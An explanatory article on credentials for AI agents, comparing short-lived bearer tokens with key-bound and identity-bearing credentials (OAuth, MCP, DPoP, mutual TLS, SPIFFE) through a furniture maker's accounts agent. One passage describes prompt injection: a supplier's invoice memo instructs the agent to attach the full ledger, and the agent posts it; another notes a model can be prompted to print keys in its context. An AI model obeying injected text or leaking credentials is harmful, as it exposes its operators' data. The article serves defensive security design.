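# Authorisation for AI agents: bearer credentials and credentials tied to a named principal

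## How an AI agent proves it is allowed to act

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose its next action and then carries it out through other software. It might open a file, query a database or pay an invoice. Most of these actions reach a service as a request, and the service checks a credential before granting or refusing it. A credential is any data that the service accepts as grounds for allowing the request, such as a password. Agents mostly use API keys (long random strings that a service gives its customers), tokens (strings, usually short-lived, that a separate server issues) or certificates (signed documents that tie a name to a cryptographic key).

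Bearer credentials work for anyone who presents them. Other credentials either work only for a party that proves control of a secret key, or state which person, organisation or program is acting. Engineers have not settled which design suits agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public how an agent could prove its authority to perform a specific action, and how an organisation should issue, update and revoke an agent's keys. Companies have already deployed agents. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys, while 21.9% treat each agent as an independent party with its own identity.

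Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation determines whether the request may go ahead. Either can happen without the other. A cinema ticket authorises entry without identifying its holder, whereas a passport proves who someone is but doesn't entitle them to see a film. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of the field by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), points out that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the authority for the specific action it is about to take.

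A principal is a person, organisation, program or agent to which a system attributes actions and grants rights. Older software often has only one principal to consider, the logged-in user. Surapani and colleagues count five layers for agents: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the tools these agents use. A service that receives a request may need information about several of these layers.

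### The parts of an agent

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works, and most agents have the same basic parts. The model takes in text and produces text. Its context window is the limited amount of text it can handle in one call. The harness is ordinary software that surrounds the model and runs on somebody's computer. The tools are functions the harness can run, such as a shell command, a web search or a call to a company's accounting system.

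A task proceeds as a loop:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request, and sends the prompt to the model.
2. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder.
3. If the model has requested a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the lengthened prompt back to the model.
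4. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user and no further tool call.

Codex sends the whole history every time, including the messages and tool outputs of earlier turns. When the history grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter list of items.

The harness contacts the accounting system on the model's behalf, so a credential can be kept in the harness without appearing in the prompt. Codex does this with its credential for OpenAI's model service, which it sends in a header of the web request, outside the text from which the service builds the prompt. But if the agent opens a configuration file that contains an API key, or a tool returns an error message that contains a token, the harness adds the key or token to the prompt with the rest of the output and sends it again with each later call. The model can then repeat it in a summary, a code comment or a message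 to another agent.

A proposal to give an agent a credential should therefore be precise about what "the agent" is. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a workload, meaning a running piece of software, that repeatedly consults a language model and a set of tools. On that definition, the credential belongs to the running software, and the model is one of the things the software consults. The text is a draft, not a finished standard, but it has gained some standing because a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has adopted it and replaced it with its own version.

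### Hashes, key pairs and signatures

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. A token that contains a document's hash refers to exactly that document, because changing even one digit in the document changes the hash.

A key pair consists of a private key, which its owner keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may know. Nobody can feasibly compute the private key from the public one. To sign a message *m*, the owner computes a signature *s* = Sign(private key, *m*). Anyone can then run Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), and the check succeeds only if someone with the matching private key signed exactly that message.

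Signatures serve two purposes in authorisation. An issuer signs a credential to stop anyone from forging or editing it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) recommends this protection because an attacker could otherwise change a token's contents, for example to extend its expiry date. The issuer's signature does not prevent copying, since a thief who copies the token also copies the signature. In the second use, called proof of possession, the party presenting the credential signs something fresh at the moment of use to show that it controls a private key without revealing the key.

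Proof of possession works only if the private key stays secret, and an agent can leak its key in a way that an ordinary server cannot. The key is a string of characters, so if it enters the model's context window, someone can prompt the model to print it. Anyone who obtains both the token and the key can do everything the agent could.

### Two questions behind one contrast

The contrast between bearer credentials and credentials tied to a named principal combines two independent choices. The first is who can use the credential, which may be any holder or only the holder of a particular private key. The second is whether the credential names a principal. All four combinations are possible.

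| Credential | Who can use it | What it names | What a thief gains from a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain API key | Any holder | Nothing | Full use of the key |
| Signed token that names a user | Any holder | A principal | Full use of the token, under the user's name |
| Token bound to a throwaway key, with no identity attached | Only the holder of the private key | Nothing | Nothing usable without the private key |
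| Workload certificate used in mutual TLS | Only the holder of the private key | A principal | Nothing usable without the private key |

A plain API key is a random string that the service looks up in a table. The table usually lists the customer who was given the key, so the service's log can show which account made a request. If a dozen agents share the key, the log cannot show which agent made it.

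A signed token can name a user and still be a bearer token, which is the combination people most often overlook. OAuth, the standard most web services use to let one program act for a user, commonly issues access tokens in this form. Kasselman and colleagues specify that one statement in the token identifies the agent and another identifies the user for whom it acts. Jones and Hardt define a bearer token as one that any party in possession of it can use in the same way as any other. The agent puts the token in a request header after the word "Bearer", and the service checks the issuer's signature and the expiry date. A thief who sends the same token gets the same result, and the log records the thief's requests as the user's activity, carried out through the user's agent.

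NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post on agents and identity, criticises bearer tokens and API keys for not proving identity. The criticism is correct in that neither shows who is presenting it, but it doesn't separate that question from whether the credential names anyone. A bearer token can carry a user's name, which lets the service apply that user's permissions and log an honest agent's actions under the right name.

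An agent can use a token bound to a throwaway key. The agent generates a key pair for one task, and the issuer writes a hash of the public key into the token. The service then requires a fresh signature from the private key with every request. The signature proves that the presenter controls the key bound to the token, but does not identify the presenter. This design is unusual in internal company systems because companies want names in their logs, although the cryptography does not require them.

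With mutual TLS, both ends of an encrypted connection present certificates and prove during setup that they control the matching private keys. The agent's certificate identifies the running workload. SPIFFE, a widely deployed framework for issuing identities to software, provides such certificates. It also provides a token that names the same workload but works for any bearer, so a thief could use a stolen copy of the token but would need the private key to use a copy of the certificate.

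The phrase "names the agent" is ambiguous when applied to a credential. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, the configured agent (its instructions and tool permissions), the running workload, and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated. Thousands of workloads may run from one configuration. A service can use a certificate that identifies one workload to determine which process is connecting, but the certificate alone does not identify the employee who started that process.

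### A ledger, a supplier and a second agent

Suppose a furniture maker runs an accounts agent. Each month a finance clerk instructs it to total what the company owes a foreign timber supplier and to post a summary to the supplier's portal in the supplier's currency. The agent reads the company's ledger with one credential and posts to the portal with another. It hands the currency conversion to a second agent, run by a different company. The second agent needs the date and amount of every invoice to apply the right exchange rates. Four things can go wrong with the credentials: one leaks, an outsider replays one, the accounts agent passes one on, or the accounts agent misuses one it rightly holds.

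A token could leak through an ordinary software error. If the ledger software fails, it could return an error page that includes the original request and its token. The harness would then add the page to the prompt, and a debugging log would keep a copy that half the engineering department can read. NIST notes that keys and tokens are often left unprotected in configuration files, markdown files and logs, which agents read and write.

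Replay is the reuse of a captured credential or message by someone it was not meant for. An outsider who finds the ledger token in that log can send their own requests until the token expires. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who takes a token from a log or crash dump and starts a new transaction for a larger amount. Binding the token to a key prevents this attack, because the outsider cannot sign the new request. It gives less protection against someone who captures the agent's complete signed message to the portal and sends it again unchanged. The portal has to block that itself by refusing messages that are old or that it has already received.

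An agent can pass on a credential without any theft. The accounts agent could copy out the invoice dates and amounts for the currency agent or, more simply, give it the ledger token. The currency agent could then read everything the accounts agent can, including payroll if the token covers it, and the ledger's log would record all of this as the accounts agent's activity. A key-bound token would not work for the currency agent. That removes both the danger and the convenience, so the company needs another way to give the currency agent a small part of the accounts agent's access.

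Misuse by the rightful holder is the hardest of the four for credentials to address. For example, a supplier writes an instruction in an invoice's memo field to attach the full ledger to the next portal posting. The accounts agent reads the memo as part of its work, the model follows the instruction, and the harness posts the ledger. This is prompt injection, where text in an agent's input makes the model follow someone else's instructions. Surapani and colleagues treat it as a form of the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority for someone who has none. Neither binding the credentials to a key nor tying them to a named principal would have prevented the posting, because the right agent presented the right credentials and could have signed every request correctly. A ledger credential covering only this supplier's invoices would have greatly reduced what the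 agent could post.

### Four positions

Defenders of short-lived bearer tokens would keep the tokens that web services already accept but make each one expire quickly and work for few purposes, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen copy. Those who favour credentials bound to a named agent's key would give every agent its own identity and private key, so that copied credentials are useless to anyone else and each action can be traced to an agent. Proponents of capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both name a resource and grant the right to use it, would authorise whoever holds the reference and let holders pass on a narrower version without checking the recipient's identity. A fourth group would keep all credentials and keys away from the model and have the harness or a separate credential broker use them on the agent's behalf. An organisation can combine this last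 approach with any of the other three, because it determines where credentials are kept but not which type they are.

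## The case for short-lived bearer tokens

Bearer tokens are simple for software to use. The harness attaches a string to each web request and the service checks it, so the agent needs no cryptographic code and no private key that it could lose. The service has to understand only one kind of token, whether the user originally proved their rights with a password or in some other way. Jones and Hardt present this as a main benefit of the design.

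Bearer tokens also pass easily through company networks. A proxy or load balancer often stands in front of a service, ends the encrypted connection and forwards the request internally. A bearer token travels through as an ordinary header. With mutual TLS, the client proves control of its key to the proxy, which then has to pass the client's certificate to the service in a separate header. Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues warn in *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* that an attacker can fake such headers if the proxy doesn't clean incoming requests. However, anyone who can read the traffic between the proxy and the service can copy a bearer token unless the operator also protects that connection.

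Defenders say the issuer can make a stolen copy nearly useless by giving the token a short life, a narrow scope (the list of actions it permits) and a fixed audience (the one service that should accept it). Servers enforce all three limits, so a carelessly written agent cannot skip them. Lodderstedt and colleagues use similar reasoning when they reject a scheme that relied on clients to send tokens only to approved addresses. They cite research showing that many clients omitted security checks or got them wrong, and prefer to put the checks in the servers, of which there are far fewer.

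The same document nonetheless says that servers "should" use key-bound access tokens, which in IETF standards means that they need a good reason not to. It also acknowledges that architecture and performance may prevent this in some deployments. Defenders of plain bearer tokens therefore have to show either that agents are among these exceptions or that the three limits reduce the danger enough.

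### From the clerk's approval to a token

Suppose the furniture maker's ledger is available to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data that Anthropic released in 2024. The ledger runs an MCP server, and the agent's harness contains an MCP client. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the July 2026 revision of the rules, builds on OAuth. For the accounts agent the sequence would run as follows:

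1. The harness sends the ledger a request without a token. The ledger refuses it with the status code 401, states the scope it requires, and points to a description of its authorisation server, which issues tokens for the ledger.
2. The harness generates a random secret and computes its hash. It opens the finance clerk's browser at the authorisation server, with the hash, the requested scope and the ledger's address in the link.
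3. The clerk logs in, sees which permissions the harness has requested, and approves them.
4. The authorisation server sends the browser back to the harness with a one-time code.
5. The harness sends the code and the random secret directly to the authorisation server. The server hashes the secret, compares the result with the hash from step 2, and returns an access token. It may add a refresh token, which the harness can later exchange for new access tokens.
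6. The harness puts the access token in the header of every request to the ledger.

The clerk's password never reaches the agent. The browser carries a code rather than a token because browsers and proxies record web addresses in histories and logs, where a token could leak. A thief who finds the code can't redeem it without the random secret. Requiring this secret is called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), and MCP clients must refuse to continue with an authorisation server that doesn't advertise support for it.

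### A decoded token

Many authorisation servers issue access tokens as JSON Web Tokens. Such a token is one long string that contains a set of statements, called claims, and the issuer's signature over them. Anyone who holds the string can decode and read the claims. A five-minute token for the ledger might contain these:

```json
{
  "iss": "login.maker.example",
  "sub": "clerk-17",
  "client_id": "accounts-agent",
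  "aud": "ledger.maker.example",
  "scope": "invoices:read",
  "iat": 1790758800,
  "exp": 1790759100,
  "jti": "a81f-20c6"
}
```

| Claim | Meaning | What the ledger does with it |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The issuer, meaning the authorisation server that signed the token | Refuses unknown issuers and picks the public key for checking the signature |
| `sub` | The subject, here the clerk who gave approval | Applies the clerk's permissions and logs the clerk's name |
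| `client_id` | The software that obtained the token | Logs that the accounts agent made the request |
| `aud` | The audience | Refuses the token unless this names the ledger |
| `scope` | The permitted actions | Refuses everything except reading invoices |
| `iat`, `exp` | Times of issue and expiry, in seconds since the start of 1970 | Refuses the token after 09:05 UTC on 30 September 2026 |
| `jti` | A serial number for the token | Groups the requests made with this token in the log |

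Real tokens usually carry full web addresses in `iss` and `aud`, and claim names vary between issuers. For example, a Microsoft token for an MCP server, shown in a troubleshooting guide by the software vendor Zuplo, has `azp` for the client and `scp` for the scope. A key-bound version of the ledger token would have one more claim, containing the hash of the client's public key.

The ledger can check the signature and all the claims without contacting the authorisation server. This makes checking fast, but the ledger goes on accepting a stolen token even after an administrator has discovered the theft. Jones and Hardt allow an alternative in which the token is only a reference to a record that the issuer keeps. The ledger may then have to look up the record, but the issuer can cancel the token at once. With self-contained tokens, the issuer has to rely mainly on expiry to end a thief's access.

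A narrow scope can widen during a long task. If the harness tries to post a correction with the token above, the ledger returns status code 403 with the missing scope. Under the MCP rules, the harness should then request a new token that covers both the earlier scopes and the missing one, so that it keeps the permissions it still needs. An agent that reads invoices in the morning and posts corrections in the afternoon therefore ends the day with a token that allows both.

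### The audience rule and the ban on forwarding

An MCP client must state which server it wants a token for, both when it asks for the user's approval and when it requests the token. The server must refuse any token not issued for it. Suppose an intruder takes over the furniture maker's travel-booking service, which trusts the same authorisation server as the ledger. The intruder collects the tokens that employees' agents send there and tries them on the ledger. The tokens' `aud` claim names the booking service, so the ledger refuses them.

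MCP servers must not pass on the tokens they receive, either. If the ledger's MCP server relies on an accounting system run by another company, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the server to get a separate token for that system. A break-in at the accounting company would then not expose tokens that work at the ledger.

These protections depend on software that doesn't always implement them. An authorisation server may ignore the client's statement of where it wants to use the token. Zuplo notes that Auth0, a widely used login service, historically expected this information under a different parameter name, and that customers have to change a setting before the standard name works. WorkOS (2026), another seller of login software, reports that implementers still widely omit both the client's statement and the server's audience check.

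A correct audience check doesn't stop the currency agent from using a ledger token that the accounts agent has handed over, because the ledger is the token's intended audience. Giving the currency agent narrower access requires another mechanism, such as token exchange, in which an authorisation server issues a second token for the recipient.

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and the draft that follows it both tell clients to send tokens in bearer form. Developers have proposed key-bound alternatives. In *feat(auth): add unified auth protocol discovery and optional DPoP support*, nypdmax (2026) submitted code to MCP's Python library for DPoP, a scheme in which the client signs each request. *EPOP* (IETF, 2026), an individual's draft that the IETF has not endorsed, would bind access and refresh tokens to the client's key and lists MCP among the protocols it could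 work with.

### How much a leaked token allows

Jones and Hardt advise issuers to keep the life of a bearer token to an hour or less. A simple calculation shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a token has a lifetime *L* and leaks at a random moment, equally likely to fall anywhere in that lifetime. On average, half of its life remains. A thief who sends *r* requests per second from that moment can make this many on average:

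*N* = *r* × *L* / 2

At 10 requests a second, a thief who steals a one-hour token halfway through its lifetime can make 10 × 3,600 / 2 = 18,000 requests before it expires. With a five-minute token, the thief can make 10 × 300 / 2 = 1,500. Both figures double if the theft happens immediately after the token is issued.

A thief may also need time to find the token. If the thief starts a delay *d* after the leak, and *d* is shorter than *L*, the average usable time falls from *L*/2 to (*L* − *d*)² / 2*L*. If *d* is longer than *L*, nothing remains. Short tokens gain far more from this than long ones do:

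| Leaked credential | Requests if the thief starts at once | Starts 2 minutes later | Starts 10 minutes later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute token | 1,500 | 540 | 0 |
| One-hour token | 18,000 | 16,820 | 12,500 |
| API key replaced once a year | about 158 million | about 158 million | about 158 million |

A five-minute token found in yesterday's debugging log is useless because it has expired, while an API key in the same log probably still works.

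The calculation assumes a single leak at a random time, but an attacker who uses prompt injection to make the agent reveal its token may be able to time the attack for just after the harness has fetched a new one. An attacker who can keep reading the log collects each new token as it appears, so a short token lifetime no longer limits the attacker's total access.

The number of requests is also only a rough measure of harm. If the ledger returns 100 invoices per request, a thief could copy 150,000 invoices with 1,500 requests, possibly every invoice the furniture maker has ever received. A limit of one request per second would cut the average to 150 requests and 15,000 invoices. A scope limited to the timber supplier's invoices would protect all the others, however many requests the thief made.

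### Refresh tokens

Short-lived tokens must be renewed often. An agent that works for eight hours on five-minute tokens needs 96 of them, and no clerk will approve 96 requests a day. OAuth usually solves this with a refresh token, which the harness sends to the authorisation server to get a new access token without involving the clerk.

The calculation above doesn't hold if a refresh token is stolen. If the refresh token lasts 30 days, the thief can exchange it for a new access token every five minutes until it expires. At 10 requests a second, a leak at a random moment in those 30 days allows an average of about 13 million requests, compared with 1,500 for the access token alone. Shortening the access token's lifetime further would not reduce the 13 million. Lodderstedt and colleagues call refresh tokens an attractive target because they represent the full access that the user granted to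 the client.

A refresh token has fewer chances to leak than an access token, since the harness sends it only to the authorisation server. An error page from the ledger could contain the access token but not the refresh token. However, the authorisation server delivers both together. The sample response in Jones and Hardt contains an access token, its lifetime of 3,600 seconds and a refresh token. If the model performs the exchange by running a shell command, the harness adds the whole response to the prompt.

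OAuth has two main defences for refresh tokens. The first applies to confidential clients, which are programs that can keep a secret, such as software on a company server. The authorisation server accepts a refresh token only from the client it was issued to, so a thief also needs that client's secret. The second is rotation, which MCP requires for public clients, such as a program on an employee's laptop, because they can't be trusted to keep a secret. Each time a public client uses a refresh token, the authorisation server cancels it and issues a new one.

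Rotation reveals a theft when both the thief and the agent have tried to use the same token. If the thief uses the stolen token first, the thief receives its replacement. When the agent later presents the original, which has been cancelled, the authorisation server treats this as a sign of copying and revokes the replacement as well. The clerk then has to approve the agent again. If the agent renews every five minutes, the thief has at most about ten minutes, because up to five can pass before the agent's next renewal and the thief's last access token can work for another five.

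The accounts agent runs only once a month, so a thief who copies its refresh token at the end of one run could use it for about a month before rotation revealed the theft. Lodderstedt and colleagues also recommend that refresh tokens expire after a period without use, but the thief's own renewals would count as use.

The company could avoid this by issuing no refresh token, because the clerk is present when the monthly task starts and a single access token could last until it finishes. That doesn't suit an agent that works unattended for days. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, says the July 2026 revision clarified the use of refresh tokens partly because agents' tasks may run for a long time and need further permissions along the way. The longer an agent works without a person, the more its security depends on a long-lived credential, even if its access tokens are short-lived.

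### What agents use in practice

Many agents don't have short-lived tokens. The most detailed count is in *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), which used a language model to classify the credentials mentioned in the description files of 5,205 MCP-related GitHub repositories. About 53% of servers relied on static credentials (API keys and personal access tokens), which are long-lived strings that a user generates for programs. Only 8.5% used OAuth, and the model classified another 26.4% as "unknown".

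Roughly 30% of the repositories did not contain real MCP servers, so the percentages are probably based on between 3,600 and 3,800 servers. The sample favours well-known projects, because GitHub's search returns only 1,000 results per query and Skverer sorted by popularity. The files describe how a server's authors expect people to set it up, which may differ from what companies run. But even if every "unknown" server used OAuth, OAuth's share would reach only about 35%, well below the share of static credentials. Skverer works for Astrix, which sells a product that gives agents short-lived credentials and, with the results, released a free tool for storing static ones.

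Static keys persist partly because many MCP tools connect to services that don't support OAuth, so the tools ask for an API key instead (*Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, Trail of Bits, 2025). Trail of Bits, a security company, found that official MCP servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab took credentials from command-line arguments or environment variables, and that these credentials often came from configuration files. The MCP standard recommends that servers take credentials from the environment if they run on the user's machine and communicate over standard input and output. Skverer's finding that 79% of API keys arrive through environment variables therefore partly reflects developers following this recommendation.

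Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse* reports a similar pattern for chatbots that can act on outside systems: 51% of their external actions use hard-coded credentials instead of OAuth. The figure counts actions, so it doesn't show what share of chatbots or companies is affected. Token Security sells software that finds and secures companies' AI agents. Its chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, says in Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* that people hard-code credentials because it is quick and convenient, and because the business users who build chatbots often don't understand OAuth. Token Security also found that 65.4% of these chatbots had never been used, although their credentials still worked. Refresh tokens that expired after a period without use would have ended that access automatically.

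*The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind*, from the identity software vendor Okta, finds that three in four plugins for Security Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for security teams, accept an API key for authorisation, though administrators may choose another method where one exists. Okta's *Securing agentic AI* puts OAuth at 5% among the methods for connecting security applications to Copilot.

All three companies profit from concern about static keys, but their figures agree with one another and with Trail of Bits' explanation. The figures support the case for short-lived tokens, because replacing yearly API keys with five-minute tokens would cut the average exposure by a factor of about 100,000. They also weaken the claim that almost all services support bearer tokens, because many accept only API keys, which are bearer credentials but long-lived ones.

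### Anthropic's test

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* announced a guide to securing agents in companies. "Zero trust" is an approach to security that verifies every request and assumes an attacker has already got in. The guide proposes one question for judging any control, quoted in the critical essay *Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Sets the Right Test*: "does this make the attack impossible, or just tedious?" The reasoning is that automated attackers have unlimited patience and pay almost nothing per attempt, so obstacles that only slow them down, such as rate limits and codes sent by text message, lose much of their value.

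The essay argues that both bearer tokens and the guide's baseline fail this test. According to the news site ForkLog, that baseline includes short-lived tokens and a unique cryptographic identity for each agent instance. The compliance-software vendor Sprinto reads the guide differently and lists expiring tokens among the controls that pass.

Whether short-lived bearer tokens pass the test of making an attack impossible, rather than just tedious, depends on the attack. Expiry prevents a thief from using a stolen token later, and a correct audience check prevents its use at another service. Within its lifetime, scope and audience, though, the thief can use it immediately and with little effort. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* objects to the test because attackers have to pay for the AI models they run, so their attempts are not free. That is a fair objection for guessing or repeated probing,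 but it matters little for bearer tokens, because a thief with a valid token needs only one attempt.

Defenders can reply that the test leaves out controls that allow an attack but limit the loss, and that for low-value actions a limit may be enough. Suppose the accounts agent uses a five-minute token to look up public exchange rates. A thief gets 1,500 free look-ups on average, which may cost the furniture maker less than managing a private key for every agent. The reply works where each request does little damage and harm grows with the number of requests, but not for a token that can approve a large payment, because the first request may cause the whole loss. The furniture maker could reasonably use a short-lived bearer token for the exchange rates, and perhaps for one supplier's invoices, while requiring stronger protection for payments.

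Accepting some risk may also help security teams keep track of agents. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, writes that when companies refuse employees' requests to use agents, the employees adopt them without approval, where the security team cannot see them. He is discussing whole projects, but the same could happen with credentials. If a company insists on key-bound tokens for services that don't support them, its employees may connect their agents with API keys instead.

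## The case for credentials bound to a named agent's key

An agent has to send a bearer token to use it, so any proxy, log or error page on the way can end up with a working copy. A private key can stay on one machine, where the harness generates it, signs requests with it and deletes it, and everyone else sees only the signatures. Supporters of key-bound credentials think this matters more for agents than for earlier software, because text that enters an agent's prompt spreads easily. If a credential can't be used without the key, the company doesn't have to trace every place the credential's text has reached.

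Supporters also want services to be able to identify which agent is calling. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) describes platforms where customers create an agent for each discussion channel, code repository or data pipeline. The employee who creates an agent usually can't issue credentials for the services it will use, so in practice all of a customer's agents share one credential and the service can't distinguish them. If each running agent has its own key, as *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) proposes, a service can grant access to one process, cut off a compromised one, and trace each action to the process that performed it.

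Different technologies provide these two benefits. DPoP, mutual TLS and HTTP Message Signatures tie a request to a key, while SPIFFE and WIMSE identifiers show whose key it is.

### One ledger request with DPoP

DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) is an extension of OAuth. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, place the proof inside the web request, not in the encrypted connection that carries it. Suppose the accounts agent asks the ledger's ordinary web interface for the timber supplier's September invoices, with the request `GET /invoices?supplier=timber&month=2026-09`. The sequence would run as follows:

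1. The harness generates a key pair and keeps the private key.
2. When the harness exchanges its one-time code for an access token, it adds a short signed statement, called a DPoP proof, that contains the public key. The authorisation server checks the signature, hashes the public key and writes the hash, known as the key's thumbprint, into the token.
3. For the request to the ledger, the harness signs a new proof that describes this request and this token.
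4. The harness sends the token in the usual header, but after the word "DPoP" instead of "Bearer", and puts the proof in a separate header.
5. The ledger checks the token's signature, expiry, audience and scope, and then checks the proof.

The five-minute token for the ledger gains one claim, `cnf` (short for "confirmation"), which contains the thumbprint:

```json
"cnf": { "jkt": "Xb4k-9wE2" }
```

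The proof is itself a small JSON Web Token. Decoded, with its long values shortened and the address written without its prefix, it might contain this:

```json
{
  "header": {
    "typ": "dpop+jwt",
    "alg": "ES256",
    "jwk": { "kty": "EC", "crv": "P-256", "x": "Qm7c", "y": "t0Lp" }
  },
  "claims": {
    "jti": "5e1c-77b0",
    "htm": "GET",
    "htu": "ledger.maker.example/invoices",
    "iat": 1790758860,
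    "ath": "R8vn-31Ja"
  }
}
```

| Field | Meaning | What the ledger checks |
|---|---|---|
| `jwk` | The harness's public key | The key verifies the proof's signature, and its thumbprint equals the one in the token |
| `htm` | The request's method | It matches the method of the request that arrived |
| `htu` | The address, without anything after the question mark | It matches the address of the request that arrived |
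| `iat` | The time of signing | It lies within a short window, for example the last minute |
| `jti` | A serial number for the proof | The ledger has not seen it before (this check is optional) |
| `ath` | A hash of the access token | It equals the hash of the token that came with the proof |

The ledger can also require each proof to include a random value that the ledger recently issued. An intruder who briefly controls the harness then can't sign proofs and save them for later.

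### When a thief replays the token

Suppose a thief finds an access token in the debugging log, on an error page from the ledger. If the thief sends the token after the word "Bearer", a ledger that supports DPoP rejects the request, because the token contains a key thumbprint and no proof came with it. If the thief generates a new key pair and signs a proof with it, the signature is valid, but the thumbprint of the thief's public key doesn't match the one in the token. Editing the token to contain the thief's thumbprint would invalidate the issuer's signature.

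The thief can do more if the log also contains the proof, which is likely if the error page repeats all the request's headers. The thief can then resend the proof with the token until the proof's time window closes. If the ledger accepts proofs for 60 seconds and does not store their serial numbers, a thief who makes 10 requests a second can make 600 by starting at once, but none by starting two minutes later. The corresponding averages for a five-minute bearer token were 1,500 and 540. If the ledger does store serial numbers, the copied proof fails on its first reuse. At 10 requests a second, the ledger has to store only about 600 serial numbers at a time, although a ledger that runs on several servers has to share the list among them.

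DPoP does little to stop an intruder from changing a request in transit, because the proof covers neither the query parameters (the part of the address after the question mark) nor the body. An intruder who controls a proxy between the harness and the ledger can hold back the original request, change `supplier=timber` to another supplier, and forward the result with the original token and proof. All the checks succeed, including the one on the serial number, because the ledger has not seen this proof before. When the accounts agent posts its summary to the supplier's portal, the same intruder could change the total, which is in the body.

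The gap is wider for MCP, because its web clients send every tool call as a POST request to one address and put the tool's name and arguments in the body. A DPoP proof for reading an invoice therefore looks the same as one for entering a correction, apart from the time and serial number. The token's scope still limits what an altered request can do. In September 2026, participants on an IETF mailing list were discussing how to bind authorised tool calls, including those made through MCP, to particular arguments.

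### Signing the connection or the message

With mutual TLS, the harness proves control of its key once, by signing a record of the setup messages when it opens the encrypted connection. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues) describes how to use this with OAuth. The authorisation server writes a hash of the harness's certificate into the access token, and the ledger compares that hash with the certificate on the connection. A thief who has only the token cannot open a connection with the matching certificate.

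The certificate can be self-signed, so a company does not need to run a certificate authority (a server that issues certificates). However, the token is tied to the certificate, not just the key, so the agent needs a new token whenever it renews its certificate. An agent with very short-lived certificates has to renew both often.

The connection's encryption protects the whole request, including the query and the body, but only as far as the connection reaches. A load balancer that ends the connection can change the request, and the service must also trust it to report the right certificate. Hardt adds that mutual TLS authenticates a connection and not individual requests, so it is a poor fit for a service that requires different levels of proof for different addresses. The ledger, for example, might require a signature for invoices but no proof for a public list of exchange rates.

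HTTP Message Signatures, a standard that the IETF published in 2024, let the sender choose which parts of a message to sign. The harness writes the chosen parts into a text in a fixed format, signs the text, and sends the signature in a header along with the list of parts. For the posting to the supplier's portal, the text might be:

```text
"@method": POST
"@authority": portal.supplier.example
"@path": /summaries
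"content-digest": sha-256=:Zk3r:
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@authority" "@path" "content-digest");created=1790758920;keyid="accounts-7"
```

The content digest is a hash of the body. The portal rebuilds the signed text from the request it received, verifies the signature, and hashes the body to check the digest. If an intruder at a proxy changes the total, the digest no longer matches. If the intruder also replaces the digest, the signature fails.

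Signing more of the message protects more of it but makes an honest proxy more likely to break the signature. Proxies often rewrite the host or path before forwarding a request, and some alter the body, for example by compressing it. Either the portal needs the original values to check the signature, or those parts must be left unsigned. DPoP has a milder form of this problem, because a ledger behind a proxy needs its own public address to check the one in the proof.

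| Method | What the agent signs | Protection for the query and body | What happens at a proxy that ends the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPoP | The method, the address without the query, the time, a serial number and a hash of the token | None from the proof | The proof passes through, but the service must know its public address |
| Mutual TLS | The setup of the connection | Both, until the connection ends | The service no longer sees the agent's certificate |
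| HTTP Message Signatures | Whatever parts the sender and service agree on | Both, if the agent signs the query and a digest of the body | The signature passes through, but fails if the proxy changes a signed part |

The furniture maker could use DPoP for reading invoices, where a changed query reveals only what the token's scope already allows. A payment instruction needs a signature that covers the amount and the recipient.

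### Stating whose key it is

A DPoP proof does not by itself show that the key belongs to the accounts agent. The token's `client_id` claim links the key to the agent, but the claim is only as reliable as the authorisation server's check when it issued the token. If the accounts agent runs on an employee's laptop and can't store a client secret securely, another program there could request a token under the same `client_id`.

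SPIFFE closes this gap for software that runs on infrastructure the company controls. It gives each workload an identifier such as `spiffe://maker.example/accounts/agent-7`. Here `maker.example` is the trust domain, a group of systems that rely on the same issuer, and `/accounts/agent-7` identifies the workload within it. WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), an IETF working group, is writing a more general standard for such identifiers, and SPIFFE identifiers are one kind of WIMSE identifier.

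The accounts agent can obtain its first credential without a password. When the agent starts, a provisioning component gathers facts about it from the platform, such as which machine it runs on and which software image the platform started. If these facts match the company's rules, the component issues a short-lived credential that ties the agent's identifier to a newly generated key. It replaces the credential and key before they expire. An attacker who copied the agent's configuration file to another computer would not get a credential there, because the facts about that computer would not match the rules.

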